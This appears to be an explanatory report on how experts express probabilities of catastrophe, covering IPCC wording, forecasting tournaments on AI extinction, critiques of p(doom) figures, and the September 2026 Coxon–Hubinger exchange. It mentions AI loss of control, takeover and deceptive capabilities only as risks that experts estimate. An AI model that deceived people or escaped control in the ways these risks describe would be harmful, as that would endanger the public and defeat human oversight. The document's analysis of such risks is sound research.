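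Awkward wording could explain part of the result for "very unlikely". The researchers had rewritten some statements to balance the test, and one of these called it "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 5% but misreads the double negative might answer 95%. If the same reader answers 5% for the other two sentences that used the phrase, the average is 35%, close to the median in the table. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase, so awkward wording is probably not the whole explanation.

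*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, reports the same result from a similar study in 24 countries and 17 languages. In every sample, people read the statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended (Budescu 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reported that only 27% of readers interpreted the words as the panel did, and 40% when they also saw the numbers.

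Hope explained how the surrogates read a 5% chance of survival, but it can't explain these errors, because the climate readers moved both high and low probabilities towards the middle. Vague words can therefore exaggerate a small risk of catastrophe. An expert who calls a disaster "very unlikely", meaning 5%, may leave readers with a figure several times too high.

That seems to contradict Kent, who feared that "unlikely" makes a danger sound too remote. Both could be right, because Kent was describing the attitude a phrase conveys, while Budescu and colleagues asked for a number. A minister who would say "perhaps 30%" if asked might still put a report aside because its summary called the danger unlikely. Neither Kent nor Budescu's team measured what readers would do.

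Budescu recommended always putting numbers beside the words and narrowing the range whenever the evidence allows. He also wanted the panel to redefine its terms to match ordinary usage. In tests on Australian and British readers, definitions based on how Americans use the words raised the share of answers that matched the definitions from 26% to about 40%. Redefining the terms would suit most climate findings, but it would make the scale worse for rare disasters, because people use "very unlikely" for a wider range than 0 to 10% and the new definition would group even more small risks together.

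Numbers also don't help if the event is vaguely defined. Budescu and colleagues pointed out that two people who agree on what "very unlikely" means might still disagree about a "large abrupt transition" in ocean currents because they have different ideas of what counts as large. "Catastrophe" and "loss of control" have the same problem.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts may prefer vague words because they think people will lose faith in someone who admits uncertainty. Half the American internists feared a similar loss of faith after a wrong prognosis. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) used five experiments with 5,780 people to test whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust.

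In the first experiment, people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000 for unemployment) or a sentence saying the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 with the estimate alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the vague sentence. The small drop for the range could have been due to chance. Trust in the people who wrote the report fell slightly with the vague sentence but not with the range.

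When van der Bles and colleagues combined their four online experiments, they found that ranges lowered trust in the numbers by only 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for vague wording. In their fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of an unemployment article on the BBC News website answered questions about it. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made readers see the figure as less certain, but had no detectable effect on their trust in it or in the statisticians.

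A small loss of trust in a number is not necessarily a failure, because someone who learns that the number could be wrong ought to rely on it a little less. But being open about uncertainty never increased trust, so forecasters shouldn't expect it to.

The first range was narrow, at about 5% either side of the estimate, while a researcher's range for AI catastrophe might run from 1% to 30%. In the third experiment, readers saw a range closer to this: unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Trust hardly changed. But trust in the figures fell by about half a point when readers saw the same range without the central estimate, and also when the text gave the range as "±99,000". This suggests that a forecaster with a wide range should also give a best guess and write out both ends of the range.

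None of this research concerned forecasts of disaster. All five experiments used British readers and facts about the past or present, and van der Bles and colleagues acknowledged that people may struggle more with uncertainty about the future or about emotional subjects such as cancer. The comparison between words and numbers was also uneven, because "somewhat higher or lower" gives less information than a numerical range. Readers may have distrusted the verbal statements because they were less informative rather than because they used words.

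### Whether scientists err towards understatement

Clear wording can't correct a forecast that forecasters have already toned down. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists tend to tone down their forecasts, and called this habit "erring on the side of least drama". They suggested that scientists value restraint and so demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Scientists may also fear that critics will accuse them of alarmism. Similarly, Herrando-Pérez et al. (2019) argued that openness about uncertainty makes the IPCC's reporting conservative.

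Brysse and colleagues compared the panel's projections with what happened later. In 2001 the panel projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. By 2007 the Arctic had less summer sea ice than in the panel's worst case. None of the panel's projections up to that time had included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, even though frozen ground holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

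Other projections were about right or too high. Warming was in line with what most of the reports projected, though the first report, from 1990, overestimated both warming and sea-level rise. The panel's claims about hurricanes were somewhat stronger than those of a later expert group. Brysse and colleagues acknowledged that they covered only a small share of all climate projections and that other explanations were possible. The studies they relied on also used much of the same data. The evidence counts against the charge that the panel routinely exaggerated, but it is weaker support for the claim that the panel generally understated.

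It also can't show whether the scientists softened their forecasts. Sea level may have risen faster than they expected, which would be an honest error, or they may have expected the faster rise and declined to publish it. The Chicago researchers could separate these explanations because they asked each doctor for two estimates, but Brysse and colleagues had only the published projections. Their proposed cause fits both explanations, since a scientist who demands extra evidence for alarming conclusions may hold back a conclusion they believe or may never come to believe it.

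Restraint has some justification, because scientists who report a danger only when the evidence is strong raise few false alarms. But they also miss more real dangers. Mastrandrea and colleagues remind IPCC authors that they can write a finding to avoid either kind of mistake, and that this choice affects what readers learn. When a danger could kill everyone, missing it is much worse than raising a false alarm.

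### How the International AI Safety Report describes its risks

The International AI Safety Report is the closest equivalent in AI to the IPCC's reports. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit in Britain. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. It covers risks from the most advanced AI, including loss of control.

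The executive summary opens by separating risks that are already causing harm from others that "remain more uncertain but could be severe if they materialise". Loss of control presumably belongs among the uncertain ones. Like the 2023 extinction statement, the sentence describes how bad the harm could be but not how probable it is. Yet the summary later says that governments wanted the report so that institutions could act in proportion to the "severity and likelihood" of the risks, which requires some estimate of likelihood as well as severity.

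In the summary, Bengio and colleagues similarly call it "plausible" that by 2030 AI progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Those options cover nearly everything that could happen. An official deciding how soon to prepare needs to know whether dramatic acceleration has a 2% chance or a 40% chance, but "plausible" could mean either.

Kent might have defended this wording, because "plausible" serves the same purpose as his unmodified "possible", which he reserved for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some researchers think extinction from AI is such an event. But Bengio wrote in his foreword that the new edition draws on work by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development to offer more specific scenarios and forecasts. He evidently thinks experts can be more specific than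 "plausible" about at least some of these questions.

Experts who can't agree on a probability can still report their disagreement. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the group meets, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. The group could then publish the lowest, middle and highest figures, with a date and a definition of the event. If Kent's board had done this in 1951, the State Department would have known that board members put the chance of an attack at anywhere from 20% to 80%. Publishing this range would have been uncomfortable, but planners would have learned far more from it than from "a serious possibility".

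## A forecasting tournament and the dispute over numbers for AI extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, collected probabilities of human extinction from 169 people and published how far their estimates differed. Researchers still cite the results, but they disagree about whether governments should use such numbers at all.

### The 2022 tournament

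The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, but only on questions resolved within about two years. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, and the rest studied nuclear war, biological weapons, climate or long-run risks in general.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a paper that draws on the results, describes the procedure. Participants first submitted their own forecasts, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the participants debated again and submitted new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

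The organisers couldn't pay forecasters for accuracy on long-range questions because the answers would come too late. Instead, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what the other forecasters will say. The hope is that forecasters who can't coordinate will do best by looking for the most defensible answer, because the others are looking for it too. The organisers also paid for persuasive written arguments.

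The medians for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reported how widely the answers on AI varied in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

| Forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction (median) | 3% | 0.38% |
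| AI causes extinction (middle half of answers) | 0.25% to 12% | about 0% to 1% |
| Extinction from any cause (median) | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause (median) | 20% | 9% |

(The first two rows cover AI experts only. A catastrophe meant roughly 800 million deaths, a tenth of humanity.)

The AI experts disagreed with each other more than they disagreed with the superforecasters. The 75th percentile of the experts' estimates is 48 times the 25th, while the two groups' medians differ by a factor of eight. The difference between the medians can still decide whether a policy is worth its cost. The safety measure described earlier, which costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk of a 1,000-unit loss, would save an expected 3 units using the experts' median and 0.38 using the superforecasters'. Yet when the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the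 risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

The form of the question may also greatly affect people's estimates. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave different examples. Nobody had tested whether the tournament had the same problem, but an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought the effect was probably smaller there, because most experts already had well-considered views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities.

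### Four months without agreement

Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them to persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically. They thought it made more sense if people look for support for their existing beliefs when they are unlikely to be proved embarrassingly wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

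Some participants had simpler explanations. By the time the experts met the superforecasters, everyone had been taking part for months and many had lost interest. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters. One participant doubted that written comments, often answered days later, could settle such complicated questions, and had wanted to set up calls instead.

A follow-up project brought together a "concerned" group, whose estimate for 2100 was 25%, and a "sceptical" group, whose estimate was 0.1%. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) reports that the concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones. The sceptics replied that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group was also readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. That difference is about what to do when facts are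 scarce, so more facts about AI would not easily settle it.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is weak evidence for the lower estimates, because someone can be good at predicting other people's forecasts without being good at predicting the future. A few months before the tournament began, two of the researchers behind it, Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock, had warned with a colleague that forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly. Feedback is slow, they wrote, and it is hard to find nearer events that stand in for the distant ones (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*).

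### A lower bar for catastrophe

The largest recent exercise produced much higher estimates, but for a much less severe disaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

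The experts estimated how much harm each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause over the next five years, dividing 100 points among five levels from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. Assuming governments and companies take no new measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level by late 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

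The tournament's corresponding figures for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. The two exercises don't necessarily contradict each other, since the tournament's threshold of 800 million deaths is far higher than a million deaths or a large financial loss. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial run showed that some AI-related harms already cost more than that each year. A legislator who takes "a 20% chance of AI catastrophe by 2030" to mean extinction has misunderstood the experts.

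Combining the 18 risks into one probability would also be a mistake, because they overlap and whatever causes one catastrophe may cause others. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If each risk had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If they always occurred together, it would be only 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability and warned readers not to infer one.

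The published figures are averages, which a few very worried people can raise. If nine experts say 5% and one says 95%, the average is 14%. The panel may also have attracted worried people. Of the 826 invited experts whom the researchers could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey, and others nominated themselves. Participants rated only the risks in their own specialities, which may be the ones that worry them most.

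### Who answers

The same problem affects nearly every estimate of AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people become AI researchers partly because they think AI can change the world, and that anyone who believes this can easily believe the change might be for the worse. They add that a high p(doom) has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment. They suspect a milder bias among forecasters, whose community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk.

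The tournament gives this some support. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. The briefing material on AI may also have raised the answers, because it listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys, four of which gave 5%. But the superforecasters saw the same list and still gave 0.38%, so the list can't fully explain the experts' 3%.

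Selection could work in the other direction too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. The survey doesn't show whether people become worried when they learn the arguments or whether only worried people bother to learn them. If the first is true, a survey of all AI researchers would understate what informed researchers believe. If the second is true, a survey of safety researchers would overstate what the evidence supports.

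### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts of extinction from AI, but not to making such forecasts as research or to companies using them privately. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people an explanation they could accept, and that an expert's feeling that the risk is 10% is not one. They then look for something better that forecasters could offer.

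People usually justify a probability estimate with a record of similar cases, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer counts as similar. Political forecasters have more trouble finding similar cases, but they can still find some. No country had left the euro by 2015, but a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as another failed negotiation or withdrawal from an agreement. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

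A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has recorded an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can then estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy harvests. No equivalent theory exists for how technology and governments will develop. Some researchers compare computers with the brain to estimate when AI will match people, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this leaves out the question of control.

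Only judgement remains, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the tournament participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

People often accept an unexplained forecast from someone with a good record. But a record of calling many elections correctly gives us little reason to believe the same person's forecast that aliens will land next year. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that no realistic record could show that a forecaster exaggerates the probability of rare events.

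### Forecasters F and G

Narayanan and Kapoor support their argument with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. F is plainly the better forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how long it would take to learn this from the forecasters' scores.

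G is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and the penalty for those is tiny. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event's true probability is p, saying 1% instead adds an average penalty of (0.01 − p)². Averaged over all of G's events, including the 99% that G gets right, the added penalty is 0.01³/3, or about 0.0000003. It is larger under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, at about 0.01²/4, or 0.000025.

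Luck has a much larger effect on both scores. F will correctly give many events a 70% chance, and three in ten of them won't happen. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so after N forecasts luck moves the average by about √(0.1/N). This effect shrinks to the size of G's penalty after 160 million forecasts with the logarithmic score and 900 billion with the Brier score. They give rounded figures of a hundred million and a trillion.

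These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so their luck differs. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with probabilities below 1%, and most of the luck would cancel out. Roughly 100,000 forecasts would then give F a 95% chance of scoring better than G, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event below 1%. When the exaggeration is extreme, counting how many events happen can reveal it with even fewer forecasts. Suppose G gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none.

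Researchers could detect a habit of exaggerating rare events if they had a few hundred suitable questions, but those questions would have to resemble AI extinction, and none do. Someone with an excellent record on bank failures and earthquakes might still exaggerate the risk of AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends mainly on the lack of similar cases, and the arithmetic adds less than it seems to.

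They also think that scoring rules give forecasters an incentive to overstate rare risks. With the logarithmic score, anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while overstating a rare risk adds almost no penalty. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, a forecaster who is unsure does best by reporting the average of the probabilities she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she is 90% sure that the risk is 0.1% and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 50%. Her average is 5.1%. Reporting this does not inflate her forecast, even though it is far above the figure she thinks most likely, because 5.1% is the probability at which she should bet.

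### What officials would use instead

A government without an estimate of the risk still has to decide how much to spend and what to forbid, and its decision will imply a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader asked whether officials should also check that their policies would be adequate if the risk is high.

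Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom bears the burden of proof. That rule is reasonable when a mistake can be corrected later, but it is harder to defend for extinction, where waiting for proof could mean waiting too long. Much of the dispute over numbers is about whether the rule should apply to extinction.

Numbers can also reveal differences that words hide. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor use this as evidence that people interpret numbers so differently that quantifying the risk is pointless. But without the number, her listeners would have assumed from the word "optimist" that she thought catastrophe very unlikely.

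Numbers also make changes easier to see. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's estimate of the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. President Biden had called an invasion a "distinct possibility" in January, but readers could not tell from that phrase whether the danger had grown since December.

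Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, make a similar case for breaking a risk into steps. For a cyberattack, they estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each stage is to succeed and how much damage follows. Two experts who disagree about the total can then find the step they disagree about. If AI is forecast to multiply damages by ten and losses don't change, the forecast was clearly wrong, whereas almost any result would fit a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase damages. The method works best where there are data. Murray and colleagues have tested it mostly on cyberattacks and don't claim that it suits slow, diffuse harms such as the disruption of work.

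Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, doubt that anyone can list the ways in which advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and argue that probabilities lose much of their meaning when the list is incomplete. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurers separately estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do something like this for terrorism: the government has asked them to estimate their losses from an imagined radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. But a forecaster doesn't need a complete list to give a probability for "more than a million deaths from any AI-related cause". The incomplete list is a good reason to distrust that figure and to include in it some probability for causes nobody has thought of.

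Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a problem that better forecasting won't solve. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would try to deflect it, so a forecast that allows for this would give a lower probability of impact than one that doesn't. It would be foolish to cancel the deflection because of the lower forecast, which assumes the attempt will be made. People who give a p(doom) usually don't state what they assume will be done to prevent the disaster. Legislators need estimates of the risk both with and without a proposed measure.

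Saeri and colleagues asked experts for something close to this. The experts' estimated chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12% when they were told to assume "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions. The study did not define the precautions, so each expert may have imagined different ones, and a legislator could not use the figures to judge a particular bill.

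### The half-seen die

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes keeping the probabilities but adding two other measures. He asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank, and to consider how likely the next roll is to show a star.

One of the three visible sides has a star, so 1/3 is a sensible probability. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, and Lohn calls this 1/6 the Belief, meaning the strength of the evidence in favour. Up to four sides could have a star, because only two are known to be blank, and he calls this 4/6 the Plausibility, meaning whatever the evidence has not ruled out. The gap between them comes from the three unseen sides. Once someone has looked at all six, Belief, Plausibility and probability are equal.

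For AI, Lohn would describe an expert's view with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. He then leaves out ignorance and calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which is 1/3 for the die. Two experts can therefore have the same probability but very different amounts of ignorance.

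| | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] |
|---|---|---|
| Belief (C) | 25% | 0.1% |
| Plausibility (C + I) | 25% | 99.7% |
| Probability, C/(C + N) | 0.25/1 = 25% | 0.001/0.004 = 25% |

The first expert claims to have seen all the relevant evidence, so her 25% is like the 50% for a fair coin. The second is more like the person guessing about two unknown football teams. He has seen almost no evidence, and the little he has seen points against catastrophe by three to one. If he finds new evidence that raises C by 0.002, his probability rises from 25% to 50%. If the first expert moves 0.002 from N to C, hers rises to 25.2%. A minister who hears 25% from the second expert should therefore pay for research and expect the number to change.

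The three numbers can also change what a disagreement seems to be about. Lohn shows that the sceptical and concerned groups in the follow-up project could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, even though their probabilities differed by a factor of 250. The sceptics' numbers might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The groups would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe. The researchers didn't ask the questions that would show whether this is true, but Lohn thinks the groups' stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs did differ.

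The method has serious limits, several of which Lohn acknowledges. Experts would have to guess at C and N, as they now guess at probabilities, but with less practice. Different rules for combining experts' views can also give very different answers. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If both assign the remainder to ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%. If both assign it to certainty that no catastrophe will happen, their combined Belief is 3% or 4.2%, depending on the rule.

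The formula for probability is also questionable. It would give a 100% probability of catastrophe for an expert with very little evidence for catastrophe and none against it, such as [0.001, 0, 0.999]. If an analyst instead split the unknown part evenly between the two outcomes, the second expert in the table would have a probability of almost 50%, not 25%.

The new terms might also mislead the public. Someone who hears that extinction is "99.7% plausible" will probably think it is nearly certain, when the speaker means that almost nothing is known. Lohn expects that large Plausibility figures could lead to more aggressive policy. Officials could skip the terms and the arithmetic and still get much of the benefit by asking the two extra questions he recommends: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't?

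### Which way AI forecasters err

Forecasts of AI progress, unlike forecasts of extinction, can already be compared with what happened, and most of them were too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the tournament's first 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI later achieved on four benchmarks, and experts had given 24.6%. One of those results was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

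The pattern continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected. The score reached 94% by September.

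Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one that its AI had found. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters had said that summer that there was only a 5% chance of this happening in 2026. He calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because the methods that work in other fields seem to fail for AI, though he notes that some experts don't think there is a problem.

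Todd's list has some weaknesses as evidence. He chose which forecasts to score, and many of them depend on whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, so one mistake about that trend could produce a dozen wrong forecasts. Forecasters also did not underestimate everything. Most correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, underestimated the revenue of the largest AI company, but events overall have moved only 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

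The risk of extinction from AI depends on at least two things: how likely someone is to build AI powerful enough to cause it, and how likely such an AI is to then do so. The forecasting record is mainly evidence about the first, so people who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate the danger. Suppose someone in 2022 gave powerful AI a 30% chance of arriving this century and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it did, for a total risk of 3%. If she raises the first figure to 90% after seeing faster progress than she expected, her total rises to 9%. If she also learns that such systems are easier to control than she thought and lowers the second figure to 2%, her total falls to 1.8%. Faster progress could raise the second figure instead, by leaving less time to make the systems safe.

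The superforecasters' answers show how much depends on the second probability. In a survey after the tournament, their median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 0.2%. When asked to assume that AI with roughly human ability or a transformative effect would arrive by 2070, they raised it to 1%. So even if they had greatly underestimated the speed of AI progress, correcting that mistake would have left their estimate well below the AI experts' 3%.

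The best forecasters also disagreed about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risk. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, which weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prefer the superforecasters if one must choose. The experts did better on AI, but that may be because they expect more from the technologies they study. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

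Researchers could show that hospice doctors were too optimistic by comparing their predictions with when the patients died. No one has a comparable record of what happens after people build AI far more capable than themselves. An official can fairly conclude from the forecasts of AI progress that powerful AI may arrive sooner than most advisers expect, and should ask any adviser whose p(doom) assumed a late arrival to revise it.

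## September 2026: an AI safety lead says "more than 10%"

The experts in the forecasting tournament gave their estimates of extinction risk to researchers, who published the medians. In September 2026 a senior employee of an AI company posted his own estimate on social media, and it soon reached millions of people who had never heard of p(doom).

### The resignation and the replies

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

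According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, rather than fake. He argued that researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were determined to be first.

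He also wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. He said many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but he had heard the same people express fear in private.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), replied within a day. He wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that Anthropic's staff really did believe AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

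Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, added that extinction or something similarly bad was possible within a few years. He said he was not speaking for the company and wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

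### What Hubinger's forecast contained

Hubinger was more specific than most people who warn about AI in public. He named an event (the death of every human), a period (the ten years to September 2036) and a minimum probability (more than 10%), and he made clear that the estimate was his own. The signatories of the 2023 extinction statement had named only the event.

Hubinger gave no upper limit, though. Someone who puts the risk at 11% and someone who puts it at 80% can both write ">10%". For some decisions the minimum is enough. The safety measure described earlier breaks even at a risk of 1% if it costs 1 unit and at 7% if it costs 7, so a minister who trusted Hubinger could approve it in either case. If it cost 30 units, it would break even at 30%, and she would need to know whether he meant 11% or 80%. If Hubinger believes the risk is 40%, he softened his forecast without saying anything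 false. He may equally have meant that he is sure the risk is above 10% but unsure how far above.

Like most people who give a p(doom), he also didn't state the assumptions behind his figure. He might have assumed that companies will go on as they are, or allowed for governments stepping in.

The closest the safety lead came to giving evidence was saying that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence. That is a reason to think superintelligence would be dangerous, but not to expect it within ten years, or to think that losing control of it would kill everyone rather than leave people alive but powerless. Two researchers could therefore agree that no plan exists and still put the risk at 1% and 50%.

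Hubinger endorsed Coxon's post, but Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, which was about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covers ten years. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over those ten years, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be 1 − 0.9^0.43, or about 4%. Coxon's sentence would be true at any probability above zero, because he wrote only that developers believe AI "could" kill everyone by then.

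The Next Web pointed out that Hubinger had given a personal estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement, and that many serious researchers put the risk far lower. The median estimate among the tournament's AI experts was 3% for the whole period to 2100. Hubinger's minimum of 10% is more than three times as high, and it covers a period about an eighth as long.

### Earlier figures from Hinton, Musk and Amodei

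Axios listed earlier estimates of a similar size from Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to show that Hubinger's view was not new. But these percentages refer to different events and periods.

| Speaker | Probability | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2023 | About 10% | Catastrophic consequences for humanity | Not stated |
| Hinton, 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes control from humans | Not stated |
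| Musk | Up to 20% | The "risk" from AI | Not stated |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Hinton, October 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction | The coming decades |

(The periods and events are as news reports gave them, so a speaker may have said more in the original interview.)

Amodei's figure of 25% is the highest in the table, but he may be less worried about extinction than Hubinger, because things could go really badly without everyone dying. If Amodei thinks two in five of the very bad outcomes would be extinction, his estimate of the chance of extinction is 10%, and if he thinks one in ten would be, it is 2.5%.

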